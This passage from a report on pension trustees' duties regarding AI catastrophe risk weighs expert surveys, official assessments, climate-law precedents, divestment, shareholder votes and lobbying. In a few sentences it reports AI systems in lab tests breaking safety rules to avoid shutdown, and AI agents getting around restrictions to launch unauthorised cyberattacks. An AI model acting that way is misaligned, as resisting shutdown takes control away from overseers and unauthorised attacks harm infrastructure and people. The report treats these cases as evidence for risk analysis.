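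The sample probably leans towards worried people. The researchers invited 826 experts from their own database or participants' nominations, and 163 completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. They also warn against treating 10% as an objective threshold, since small changes in the definitions could push a risk above or below it.

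Trustees also cannot combine the 18 risks into one probability, because the risks overlap and the researchers did not ask for a combined figure. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues put the tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournament they use for comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, defined catastrophe much more strictly, requiring about 800 million deaths. Its participants made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

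The 10% and 0.01% estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and much of the gap comes from counting different events. An event that would halve a pension fund is worse than the mildest Delphi catastrophe but milder than the tournament's. If both groups judged well, its probability should lie between their figures, but that range is too wide to settle much. In the worked example of two portfolios, a cautious member should hold fewer AI shares if the chance of a recoverable catastrophe exceeds about 0.6%, and the range includes probabilities both above and below that threshold.

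A trustee who cites either study therefore needs to quote its definition as well as its number. Suppose a board writes only that "experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%". A member's lawyer could point out that the definition includes losses the fund would hardly notice, and ask why the board had ignored the tournament. A board that cited only the 0.01% could likewise be challenged for ignoring the higher estimate. It would be safer for the board to give both figures, explain why they differ, and state which events would hurt the fund.

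### What official assessments add

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It says that some experts find human extinction from loss of control of AI plausible, while others think such outcomes implausible. It describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the danger as "unusually ambiguous". It concludes that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape control, but its evidence dates from before December 2025, and AI agents have advanced considerably since then.

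The report is more definite about other dangers, such as cyber security, where there is now solid evidence of harm. The case for loss of control still rests on theory, modelling and laboratory tests. A trustee could therefore treat an AI-aided cyberattack much like any other known risk, but would need to take more care in presenting loss of control.

In a preliminary assessment published in July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and noted that in laboratory tests some systems had broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. Bengio, a co-chair, said in a statement that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific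 panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

These are good sources for a board paper, because a court would find it hard to call trustees eccentric for taking seriously what a UN body had told governments. But Bengio led both groups, so trustees should not treat the sources as fully independent. The lack of a guarantee of safety is also weak evidence of danger, since scientists can't guarantee that most things are safe.

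Both groups also say that governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, while those that wait for clear evidence may get it too late. Trustees face a milder form of this dilemma, because a fund that sells some AI shares can buy them back the next year. The cost of selling too soon is mostly the return the fund misses in between.

### Climate models that were too mild

Climate change is an imperfect example of what proper evidence looks like. The analyses drew heavy criticism even though trustees had temperature records going back to the nineteenth century, an agreed measure of the danger in degrees of warming, and ready-made scenarios from a network of central banks.

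The actuary Sandy Trust (2024) collected figures that six British investors had published on how climate change would affect their yearly returns. Most were a few tenths of a percentage point. One investor expected to lose 0.2 points a year if the world cut emissions in an orderly way, but only 0.1 points in a "hot house" world that failed to do so. Losing 0.1 points a year for forty years makes a pension pot about 4% smaller, so on these figures unchecked warming would cause only a small loss.

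In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), the IFoA and the University of Exeter called such results implausible. They objected that some models even showed economic gains in a hot-house world, which climate science suggests the economy might not survive. In 2024 they argued for planning around the worst case, according to the University of Exeter's *Actuaries call for policymakers to consider risk of climate 'ruin'*. In February 2026 the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published the judgements of more than 60 climate scientists, who thought economic models consistently understate the damage.

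The criticism reached people who relied on the models. Mark Hill writes in *Trustees can make climate scenario analysis decision useful* that the Pensions Regulator urged trustees in April 2023 to think carefully about the stories behind their scenarios. Nordic ESG Lab found that Danish pension funds also suspected that their models understated physical damage, especially over long periods.

A trustee who relied on one of these models probably has a good legal defence, even if the figures were badly wrong, because they would have expert advice and figures on file. AI has no long record or agreed measure, so a model of its risks would rest even more on its author's assumptions. If a court required climate-style modelling before trustees could consider AI, it would be asking for evidence that nobody has, and that kind of modelling has misled people about climate risk.

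Climate change also shows how a danger can come to count legally. The FMLC says people once regarded some wider climate risks as "too remote and insubstantial", a phrase the Law Commission used in 2014. In 2024 the FMLC told trustees to reconsider those risks because physical damage, new regulation and lawsuits had become apparent. AI-aided cyberattacks have arguably reached that stage, but loss of control over AI hasn't, because no one has yet suffered a loss from it that a trustee could cite.

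### Numbers and narrative

Where figures are weak, the FMLC says trustees should expect to explain their decisions with "numbers and narrative". It accepts that trustees may turn down an investment whose return has been quantified because of a risk they can describe only in words. Figures for the distant future are at best projections, and they become more speculative the further ahead they extend. The FMLC also accepts that some effects of climate change matter enough to consider even though it is difficult to give them probabilities.

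This applies well to AI, because the difficulty is the lack of probabilities, which isn't peculiar to climate. Suppose a manager offers trustees the chance to invest in a thirty-year loan for building data centres, at a projected return of 7%. Trustees could refuse because a serious accident might lead governments to shut down the AI systems that the data centres serve. They wouldn't need to estimate the probability of a shutdown, but they would need to explain how it would lead to default and why the extra interest didn't make up for that risk.

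The FMLC goes further on climate change, finding it very hard to accept that responsible trustees could disregard the subject because it is uncertain. Trustees can't assume that a judge would extend this to AI catastrophe. The FMLC relied on the potential financial significance of climate change, and an AI disaster could be at least as costly. But climate change is already causing losses, so the uncertainty is mostly about how bad it will get. With loss of control of AI, it is also uncertain whether the event can happen at all.

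### Keeping speculation within bounds

If a vivid story were enough, trustees could justify almost any investment decision. One could sell every AI share for fear of humans losing control of AI, another could buy more because AI might be the only way to stop the next pandemic, and a third could buy farmland in case a solar storm destroys the power grid. A trustee can always imagine a loss large enough to outweigh its tiny probability, and no fund member could prove the trustee wrong.

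Proportion limits this. Suppose again that a catastrophe would halve the fund, and that the member has a γ of 3, a fairly high level of risk aversion. The most she should pay each year to remove the danger entirely depends on its probability:

| Yearly chance | Share of the fund | For a £2 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1.5% | about £30 million |
| 0.1% | about 0.15% | about £3 million |
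| 0.01% | about 0.015% | about £300,000 |

If trustees move 10% of the fund out of AI shares, and those shares then do five percentage points better than their replacements, the decision costs 0.5% of the fund that year, or £10 million. To justify that cost every year, trustees would need to believe that the yearly chance of catastrophe is at least a third of 1% and that the protection is complete. Partial protection is worth proportionately less. The top tournament figure, 0.35% over about eight years, comes to only about 0.04% a year. The Delphi study's 10% over five years comes to about 2% a year, but it covers events that might not hurt the fund. Trustees who make a large change on this evidence are therefore relying mostly on their own judgement, and the case for a smaller change is much stronger.

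A day's training or a vote costs the fund so little that weak evidence is enough to justify the expense. Trustees still need some reason to expect a benefit.

Trustees should also be consistent. If a board spends an afternoon on loss of control of AI but has never discussed nuclear war or a natural pandemic, a sceptical judge would have reason to suspect its members of pursuing a personal cause. The FMLC recognises the danger that trustees may concentrate so hard on one subject that they neglect others. They should apply the same standard of evidence to AI's benefits as to its dangers. A trustee who accepts a forecast of 10% economic growth from AI on the word of a few enthusiasts can't reasonably dismiss warnings from equally qualified people as speculation.

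### What to write down

A sound record need not be long, but it should let a stranger reconstruct the decision. For a £2 billion scheme, it might contain:

1. The question the board considered, such as how a severe AI-aided cyberattack would affect the scheme over the next ten years.
2. The sources it read, with their dates and definitions, including at least one that thought the danger remote.
3. One or two scenarios with estimated losses. If the scheme holds 60% in shares and they halve, it loses £600 million before any change in its other assets.
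4. The advice it received, what the advisers assumed, and what they left out.
5. The options it considered, including doing nothing, and the likely cost of each.
6. Its decision and its reasons, in financial terms that members could understand.
7. When it will look again, for example after a year or after a serious incident at a major developer.

The FMLC suggests that trustees consider what members as a body would want to know about a decision, which is a useful check on the sixth item. A board that decides to change nothing should keep the same record. Trustees should write the record when they make the decision, since a judge may distrust reasons given only after a complaint.

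Pension advisers have begun to raise AI safety. In September 2026, two specialists at the pension consultants Hymans Robertson discussed it in Actuarial Post's *Recent AI developments*. They described an incident during testing in which large numbers of AI agents worked together, got around restrictions and launched unauthorised cyberattacks. They saw the main issue for investors as systemic risk to infrastructure, financial markets and companies' operations. They also discussed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned that companies were building powerful systems faster than they could reliably control them.

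They treated extinction cautiously, noting that experts disagree. They presented it as mattering to investors in practice because of how people respond to the fear of it. Stricter regulation and slower releases could reduce AI companies' profits, and members might press trustees to act. Trustees can consider these effects without deciding whether the fear is justified, much as the FMLC tells them to consider governments' responses to climate change.

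The two consultants recommended setting aside meeting time for training, questioning asset managers, analysing scenarios and monitoring developments. They gave no probabilities or estimated losses, so a board that followed their advice would still have to find those itself. But these steps cost little, the present evidence easily supports them, and they would give the board most of what it needs for its record.

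## Whether one fund's sales, votes or lobbying can reduce the danger

Even a vote, which costs a fund little, needs some prospect of reducing the danger. Trustees can prepare for a recoverable catastrophe by changing what the fund holds, but their only financial reason to act on a terminal one is to make it less likely.

If the trustees' action can't reduce the danger, its expected financial benefit is zero, and members get nothing for what they pay. An American fiduciary would have no financial purpose to cite, and an English judge could object, as in the miners' case, that the benefit was too remote.

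Suppose a £10 billion fund votes for a proposal asking an AI developer to test its models more thoroughly. The vote reduces the danger only if it helps the proposal succeed, the company carries it out, the tests stop a disaster that would otherwise have happened, and no rival causes a similar one. If the tests would cut the fund's chance of losing everything by one in 10,000, they are worth £1 million to the fund. If the vote raises the chance of the tests happening by one in 10,000, it is worth £100, roughly what it costs to have someone read the proposal. Trustees can't measure either probability, but they can judge whether selling, voting or lobbying is more likely to work.

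### Selling the shares

When a fund sells its shares in an AI developer, the buyer pays the fund and the company's bank balance doesn't change. The sale could still matter if enough investors sold that the share price fell and stayed low. The developer would raise less from any new shares, and it would have to give its staff more shares to keep their pay the same. It might then build fewer data centres or train its next model later.

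Alphabet, Google's parent company, is hard to pressure in this way. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, its operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash in 2025. It spent $91.4 billion of that on capital investment such as data centres and $45.7 billion on buying back its own shares, so it hardly depended on pension funds to buy them. It gave staff about $25 billion in shares that year. Compensating them for a 1% fall in the share price would have cost about $250 million, less than 0.2% of its profit.

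Refusing to buy new shares or bonds directly withholds money from the company issuing them, which matters more if the company is young and spends more than it earns. Even then, another investor will usually buy them instead.

Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, a law review article on how diversified funds should use their influence, considers the same problem for fossil fuels. A fund can defend selling on portfolio grounds only if selling is more likely to reduce the danger than keeping the shares and pressing the company to change. Otherwise the disaster damages everything else the fund owns, and those losses far exceed whatever it saved by selling. The seller also passes its votes to a buyer who may care less about the danger. Gordon presumes that most supporters of divestment hope a public sale will help bring about legislation. That is possible, but it makes selling an expensive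 form of lobbying, since the fund gives up any further gains on the shares.

### How shareholders have voted on AI

Voting is much cheaper. In the United States, federal Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders who own enough shares put proposals on a company's ballot. Most of these proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore even one that wins a majority.

Shareholder support for AI proposals has fallen since the earliest votes. Sustainable Investor's *AI proposals ask tech giants to go beyond platitudes* reports the early results at Microsoft and Apple. The investment firm Arjuna Capital then led proposals on AI-generated misinformation at Meta and Alphabet, which Goldman's *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (2024) described just before the votes. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6%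 in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Microsoft's shareholders rejected three proposals on AI risks in December 2024 (GeekWire, *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*), and Alphabet's rejected three more in June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech*, 2025).

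| Company and date | Subject of the proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on the company's use of AI | 37.5% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Oversight of the data AI uses | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Checks on human rights abuses | 26.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Effect of AI and data centres on emissions targets | 18.4% |
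| Meta, 2026 | Oversight of the data AI uses | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Oversight of the data AI uses | 12.2% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Board oversight of AI | 3.7% |

None of these proposals asked a company to test its models for catastrophic abilities. The closest was the Alphabet proposal, which would have added AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit committee. Its supporters argued in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in an investor network's database, that formal oversight would make serious harm less likely and cheaper to remedy. The proposal won the least support of the nine. Alphabet cited the Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025 as a reason to vote no. That committee may have been a response to earlier shareholder pressure,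 but the company's filings don't show whether it was.

The December 2025 vote at Microsoft on a proposal about AI data gives some idea of how little one fund's vote can do. Microsoft's official count was 684 million votes in favour and 4.44 billion against, so about 1.9 billion votes would have had to switch sides for the proposal to pass. A fund that switched the votes of 7 million shares, worth billions of dollars, could have raised support from 13.4% to 13.5%.

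Low support does not prove that investors would reject a proposal on catastrophic risk. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. A precise request to test whether AI helps people with biological weapons might therefore do better than a general call for oversight. At the defence software company Palantir, 56% of investors other than insiders backed a human rights assessment, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's shareholders will vote on a proposal, supported by the group, that asks whether customers such as armed forces are misusing the company's AI and cloud services. The proposal's filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much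 as last year's filers held.

American shareholders may soon find it harder to get proposals onto a ballot. For the 2026 season, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals. Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, whereas four had survived its objections the year before. Keel, May and Pustulka report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that SEC staff stopped reviewing the remaining requests in August 2026. The SEC has since proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which would leave disputes to the states where companies are incorporated, as Ballotpedia explains. Some shareholders are asking companies to keep the old procedure voluntarily, and Microsoft agreed to do so through 2027 in a settlement that Mr. CorpGov (2026) describes in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder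 Proposals*.

### Founders, private companies and control

At two of the largest developers, outside shareholders can't win a vote that the founders oppose. Glass Lewis calculates that founders hold 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, though they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value. Special shares that carry ten votes each make this possible. A pension fund can therefore use its vote there only to show the founders its views.

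Founders' control hides some of the support for AI proposals, but not a majority. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates them by assuming that every ten-vote share was voted with the board. Without those shares, support for the proposal on AI data rises from 12.2% to 37.6%, and for the one on misinformation from 9.3% to 28.6%. Support for the proposal on board oversight of AI reaches only 11.5%. By the same method, support for giving every share one vote is 96%, so outside investors do vote against the board when a proposal persuades them.

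No founder holds a majority of the votes at Microsoft or Amazon, so other shareholders' votes count for more there. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so its shares give many pension funds an indirect stake in a leading developer that they couldn't buy on the stock market.

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised money privately for years, and few pension funds invested directly. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan did, joining an Anthropic funding round in September 2025. Even a large stake in these companies brought little control. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic had the power to elect most of its directors, and a non-profit foundation appointed OpenAI's directors. An investor in a private funding round has the most influence before it pays, when it can ask to see safety test results as a condition of investing, but that influence is weak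 if other investors are waiting to take its place.

### Private talks, and directors who may refuse

Large investors do much of their persuading in meetings with companies. A two-person team for this work might cost a £10 billion fund £250,000 a year, or 0.0025% of its assets. Norway's sovereign wealth fund published its expectations on AI in August 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, and companies to explain their systems and manage the risks. The expectations apply to companies of every kind, and most of them could comply without discussing catastrophic risk.

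In 2018 the hedge fund JANA Partners and the California teachers' pension fund wrote to Apple asking for better parental controls on children's screen time. Rissman's *When Fiduciaries Collide* cites the episode as a precedent. Apple added new controls later that year. Outsiders can't be sure the letter caused the change, but the request was easy to grant because it cost Apple little and gave no rival an advantage.

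Rissman describes steps a fund can take if talks fail, from advisory proposals to votes against executives' pay and against directors, and finally a contest for board seats. Each step costs more than the last, and even a successful campaign against a director may achieve nothing, because the board can refuse the resignation. BlackRock and State Street no longer press American companies hard, which Rissman blames on February 2025 guidance from SEC staff about when large shareholders may keep using a short disclosure form meant for passive investors. Trustees who dislike how their manager votes can increasingly cast their own votes or choose a special stewardship service, but the services Rissman describes mainly concern climate and social issues.

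Directors can also lawfully refuse when a trustee asks a developer to accept a loss for the sake of the wider economy, even though the trustee may be acting properly by asking. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider investors who own the whole market, not only the value of Meta itself. A Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, dismissed the claim because directors owe their duty to the long-term value of their own company's shares.

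Trustees can reduce this conflict by choosing what they ask companies to do. A company's board may spend money on safety if it reasonably believes that a serious accident would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions. The conflict remains for a disaster so large that most of the damage would fall on people outside the company.

Laster noted that a company can change its charter to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Rissman knows of only two listed companies that have converted, neither of them an AI developer, and proposals asking others to do so usually won 2% or 3% of the vote. Anthropic and OpenAI are already public benefit corporations, so their directors have more legal freedom than Alphabet's to accept lower profits for safety, though they aren't required to do so.

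### Why each fund leaves it to the others

A fund that spends money on preventing a disaster pays the whole cost but receives a small share of the benefit. Suppose there are 100 funds of equal size, and each can spend £1 million a year pressing AI developers to be safer. Each contribution reduces expected losses by £20 million across all the funds, or £200,000 for each. The table shows what one fund gains or loses.

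| | The other 99 contribute | The other 99 don't |
|---|---|---|
| This fund contributes | Gains £19 million | Loses £800,000 |
| This fund doesn't | Gains £19.8 million | Gains nothing |

Whatever the others do, the fund is £800,000 better off if it keeps its money. If every fund reasons this way, none contributes, although each would gain £19 million if they all did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, a fund would contribute alone only if it received more than 5% of the total benefit. Norway's fund, one of the world's largest investors, owns about 1.5% of listed shares.

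Net Zero Investor's *Climate fiduciaries* (2026) describes a climate version of the dilemma with three pension funds. When one fund invests in new fossil-fuel projects, it harms the other two, and each has less reason to stop while others continue. Lawyers it quotes think extending fiduciary duty to system-level risks could weaken the dilemma. If every trustee had to help reduce those risks, none could gain by holding back. Merely permitting trustees to act wouldn't do this, because they could still leave the work to others.

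In *Climate Change and Investment Duties*, a commentary on the FMLC's paper, the barrister McCreath (2024) sees the same problem in English trust law. The FMLC suggested that trustees ask their advisers whether they could manage climate risk better by working with other funds, but didn't set out the steps. McCreath thinks the idea fits awkwardly with the traditional prudent person test. In its consultation response, UKSIF also listed collective action among the barriers trustees face.

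Pooling costs makes the dilemma easier to solve. If the 100 funds hired one team for £1 million, each would pay £10,000 and would break even if the team's work reduced its expected losses by that amount. Any fund could still refuse to pay, but it would save so little that its trustees might prefer to contribute and have a say in the team's work.

### The dispute over portfolio-wide stewardship

Legal scholars disagree about whether large diversified investors can make much difference. Gordon argues that efforts to improve one company do little for an index fund, which has already diversified away the risks of single companies. He says the fund should instead use its influence against dangers to the whole market, and his examples are climate change, financial instability and social instability. He thinks this fits ERISA's rule that fiduciaries act only for members' benefits, and that pension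 managers who ignore market-wide dangers are falling short.

In his main example, a large bank's managers resist an activist investor who wants the bank to take more risk, and index funds only have to side with the managers, which they do because a bank failure would hurt everything they own. The AI equivalent would be a developer delaying a release for more testing while a hedge fund campaigns to replace its directors. Pension funds would only have to vote against the hedge fund. Their votes would make little difference at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders can already defeat an activist, but they might at Microsoft or Amazon.

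Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, are much more pessimistic about asking a company to lose money for the sake of the portfolio. They examine law professor Madison Condon's example, in which BlackRock makes ExxonMobil and Chevron cut their emissions by 40%. The two companies' shares fall by 20%, which costs BlackRock's portfolios $6.3 billion, but the lower emissions save its other holdings $9.7 billion, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

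The calculation assumes that no other oil company pumps more to fill the gap. If rivals cancel out more than about 35% of the benefit, BlackRock's portfolios lose money. Kahan and Rock cite a study that estimated replacement at around 50%. At that rate, the benefit would be $4.85 billion and the portfolios would lose about $1.5 billion.

Slowing down a single AI developer has the same weakness. If Microsoft held back a product for six months, its customers could switch to a rival, perhaps one that tests its models less. The fund would share Microsoft's loss and gain little or no safety. Switching between AI models can take days, while opening a new oil field takes years, so rivals could offset more of the reduction than they would in oil.

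Some precautions avoid this problem. Kahan and Rock give the deliberately trivial example of ExxonMobil fitting energy-efficient windows in its offices, which costs money but gives no rival a reason to fit worse ones. Guarding a model against theft works in much the same way, as does testing whether it would help someone make a pathogen, if the test barely delays the release. If a measure costs the company nothing, a diversified owner needs to know only that it reduces the danger, not by how much. Trustees therefore have a better case for supporting targeted precautions than for supporting a pause at one company.

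Kahan and Rock also point to conflicts between an asset manager's clients. A manager owes duties to investors in both its technology fund and its global fund, and a costly safety measure could hurt the technology investors and help the global ones. A pension scheme that offers members both kinds of fund has a smaller version of the same conflict. Managers' own incentives are also weak, because they earn only a small fee on any increase in value.

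Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, tests the optimistic theory on climate change and finds little promise in it. Most companies are private or have a powerful insider. In a group of 253 listed oil, gas and coal companies, insiders own more than 5% of the shares at two-thirds of them. Index funds also bear only part of the harm. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. Investors also discount the future heavily. Damage of $100 in thirty years is worth $55 today at a 2% discount rate, which is within the range most experts recommend for climate damage, but only $13 at the stock market's 7%.

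These objections apply unevenly to AI. Insider control is at least as serious a problem, since founders hold most of the votes at two of the leading listed developers. Discounting matters less if the danger is close. Damage of $100 in five years is worth $91 today at a 2% discount rate and $71 at 7%. A global cyberattack or pandemic would also hit rich countries' companies hard, so index funds would bear more of the harm than they do from climate change. Deaths and household losses would still mostly fall outside the portfolio.

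Gordon (2023), replying to Kahan and Rock in a paper also called *Systematic Stewardship*, accepts that present institutions and politics limit how deeply asset managers can engage with systematic risks. But he thinks Kahan and Rock give too much weight to company law's focus on one firm at a time, because practice has already moved beyond it. His original article gives the example of large investors applying the same voting policies everywhere, such as opposing boards whose directors stand for election in different years, even at companies that would be better off with one. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, is closer to the sceptics and doubts that the approach would produce net gains in practice.

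The two sides disagree more about costly demands than cheap ones. Gordon's strongest example asks funds only to oppose an activist, and Kahan and Rock accept that owners have clear incentives to seek changes that don't reduce a company's value. Some opponents would rule out the whole approach. Rissman reports that a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, would stop public pension funds from treating as material any risk that mainly concerns events that are "systemic, general, or not investment-specific in nature". Under such a law, a trustee could not justify a response to AI catastrophe by citing the danger to the whole fund, however effective the response.

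### Acting together and antitrust law

Funds that act together have more influence and can share costs, but in the United States they also risk antitrust claims. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. The states alleged that the three managers used their stakes in competing coal companies and their membership in climate groups to push the companies to produce less coal, which raised energy prices. The managers denied the allegations. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead.

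Since then, BlackRock has won back Texas's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them, according to Bernd (2026) in *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*. In November 2026 the Democrat Nathan Johnson won the election for Texas attorney general, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. Neither change settles whether investors who press rival companies in the same direction can break antitrust law.

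Pension funds' antitrust risk depends on what they ask for. If twenty funds agreed to make every large AI developer delay its next model, customers would have less choice and might pay more, and the states describe the coal campaign in the same way. Kahan and Rock observe that outsiders often can't tell whether an investor wants less output to protect the climate or to make an industry more profitable. Gordon thinks reducing market-wide risk is different from weakening competition because it also protects workers and consumers, but a fund might have to make that argument in court.

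Asking each developer separately to publish its safety tests carries much less antitrust risk, because it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. Funds that decide independently and happen to vote the same way also run less risk than funds that agree on a common position. However, the requests with the least antitrust risk also tend to change companies' behaviour the least.

### Lobbying for regulation

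A law could reach private and founder-controlled developers, which shareholders' votes can't. Because it would bind their rivals at the same time, it would also remove much of the competitive response that weakens pressure on one company. Tallarita concludes that people who want less climate damage should put their effort into legislation and regulation instead of index fund stewardship. American antitrust law is also more forgiving of lobbying. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, companies and investors may generally ask the government together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

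One fund would find it hard to justify paying for a lobbying campaign alone. Suppose a testing law would cut the chance of a terminal catastrophe by one in 1,000, which is worth £10 million to a £10 billion fund. A £2 million campaign would have to raise the chance of the law passing by 20 percentage points to break even. If 100 such funds split the cost, each would pay £20,000, and the campaign would only have to raise that chance by 0.2 percentage points.

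AI companies can still lobby against those funds with far more money, and a national law doesn't bind foreign developers unless they want to sell in that country. Rissman expects pension fiduciaries to hesitate to pay lobbyists with no guarantee of success. An American plan would also need to show that its spending on lobbying served members' financial benefits, which is harder for a political campaign than for a vote.

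Shareholders can also influence laws through the companies they own. Gordon suggests that if one large fossil-fuel producer takes costly steps on climate, it gains a reason to support laws that make its rivals do the same. Trustees could ask AI developers to disclose what they lobby for, or to stop opposing safety rules that they say they could meet. Complying would cost a company almost nothing, and no competitor would gain by refusing.

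Speaking publicly costs even less. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, called for governments to regulate AI in 2023. Smaller funds can speak through trade bodies such as UKSIF, whose more than 300 members manage over £19 trillion. In a consultation response, UKSIF asked for official guidance to help trustees understand AI as a systemic risk. Funds could also use trade bodies to ask governments to require developers to test their models, at little extra cost.

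## Whether trustees can be compelled to act: what the climate lawsuits decided

Trustees who choose to study AI catastrophe, or to vote on it for financial reasons, are usually legally safe if they keep good records. A member who sues trustees for doing nothing has a harder task, because she must persuade a judge that they were obliged to act. No court appears to have decided such a claim about AI. Members have brought similar claims about climate change in Australia, Britain and Canada, while members in New York sued because their funds had acted on it.

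### McVeigh and the Australian settlement

Mark McVeigh was 23 when he sued his Australian workplace pension fund, the Retail Employees Superannuation Trust (Rest), in 2018. He had paid in since 2013 and couldn't withdraw his savings until 2055. *From Bushfires to Misfires* (Colombo, 2021) recounts that he at first alleged only that Rest had broken the Corporations Act by refusing to explain how it was managing climate risk, and that Rest replied by pointing to its website.

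He then widened the claim, arguing that Rest had breached its duties as a trustee by not making its investment managers report on climate risk to the board. He also wanted Rest to follow the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international body whose voluntary standards many companies and funds had adopted. According to Clifford Chance (2020), he sought declarations that Rest had broken both statutes and its equitable duties to him.

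A judge came closest to assessing the case in January 2019, when McVeigh asked the court to cap the legal costs he would owe if he lost. Justice Nye Perram called the basic structure of his case "relatively straightforward and not hopeless" and thought it raised a socially significant issue. He declined to set a cap at that stage because McVeigh hadn't shown what he could afford or whether he would continue the case without one.

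The parties settled on 2 November 2020, shortly before the trial. In its statement, Rest (2020) acknowledged that climate change was a "material, direct and current financial risk" and could have catastrophic economic and social consequences. It listed nine initiatives, including reaching net zero emissions by 2050, publishing its holdings, testing at least two climate scenarios and actively considering every climate-related shareholder resolution. Rest agreed with McVeigh only "to continue to develop its management processes", and the nine initiatives appear as things that he "acknowledges and supports", although Jones Day's *Landmark Settlement of Lawsuit Against Australian Superannuation Fund Over Climate Change Risks* (2020) describes them as promises.

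Colombo suggests that the case may help turn a permission to consider climate risk into a duty. A settlement can't do that alone because, as the Australian lawyers' magazine LSJ explains, no judge has decided anything, so nobody outside the agreement has to follow it. Rest may have settled because it feared losing, or simply to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial. The settlement does show that a fund with about A$57 billion was willing to describe a slow, uncertain, economy-wide danger as a present financial risk, and lawyers can quote that description to other trustees.

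### Australia's "best financial interests" duty

When McVeigh sued, Australian statute required trustees to act in members' "best interests". The Your Future, Your Super reforms changed this to "best financial interests" from 1 July 2021. They also shifted part of the burden of proof to trustees, so when the regulator seeks a civil penalty, the court presumes a breach unless the trustee can point to evidence that there wasn't one.

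McVeigh could have brought most of his claim under the new wording, because he argued that climate change threatened his savings. The separate duty to act with a prudent trustee's care, skill and diligence stayed in place. But he could no longer have argued that his "interests" included the climate he would retire into. Trustees who adopted something like Rest's net zero target would need to document a financial reason for it. Under the new wording, a member could still succeed in asking an Australian fund to consider an AI-driven market collapse, but not in asking it to consider the risk that AI might kill her.

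Pension Policy International's republished article *How fiduciary duty is shaping pension fund attitudes towards climate risk* describes Australia as a leader in bringing sustainability into trustees' duties. The 2021 amendment goes against this for non-financial considerations.

Another part of the reforms may discourage trustees more than the new wording does. Each year the regulator compares the long-run returns of default pension products with benchmarks built from market indexes. A product that lags its benchmark by more than half a percentage point a year fails, and after two failures in a row it can't accept new members. If a trustee moved 12% of a product's assets out of AI shares and the replacements returned five percentage points less each year, the product would lag by 0.6 points and fail. A trustee could cite the test as a good financial reason for refusing a member's request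 to sell.

### McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme

The Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS) is Britain's biggest pension fund. In 2021 two of its members, the academics Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, tried to sue the directors of its trustee company personally. McGaughey (2025), in *Fossil fuel divestment, directors’ duties, and derivative claims*, writes that they crowdfunded the case. They wanted to reverse cuts of roughly 30% to defined-benefit pensions and make the fund sell its fossil-fuel assets. Their climate claim was that the directors had failed to plan adequately for that sale.

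The claimants brought a derivative claim, in which an outsider or minority owner enforces a company's rights because the people in control won't. The trustee company's structure made this tempting. As Pensions Barrister's *McGaughey v USS Ltd* (2023) explains, its directors were also its members, a role much like that of shareholders, so the people entitled to complain about the directors were the directors themselves.

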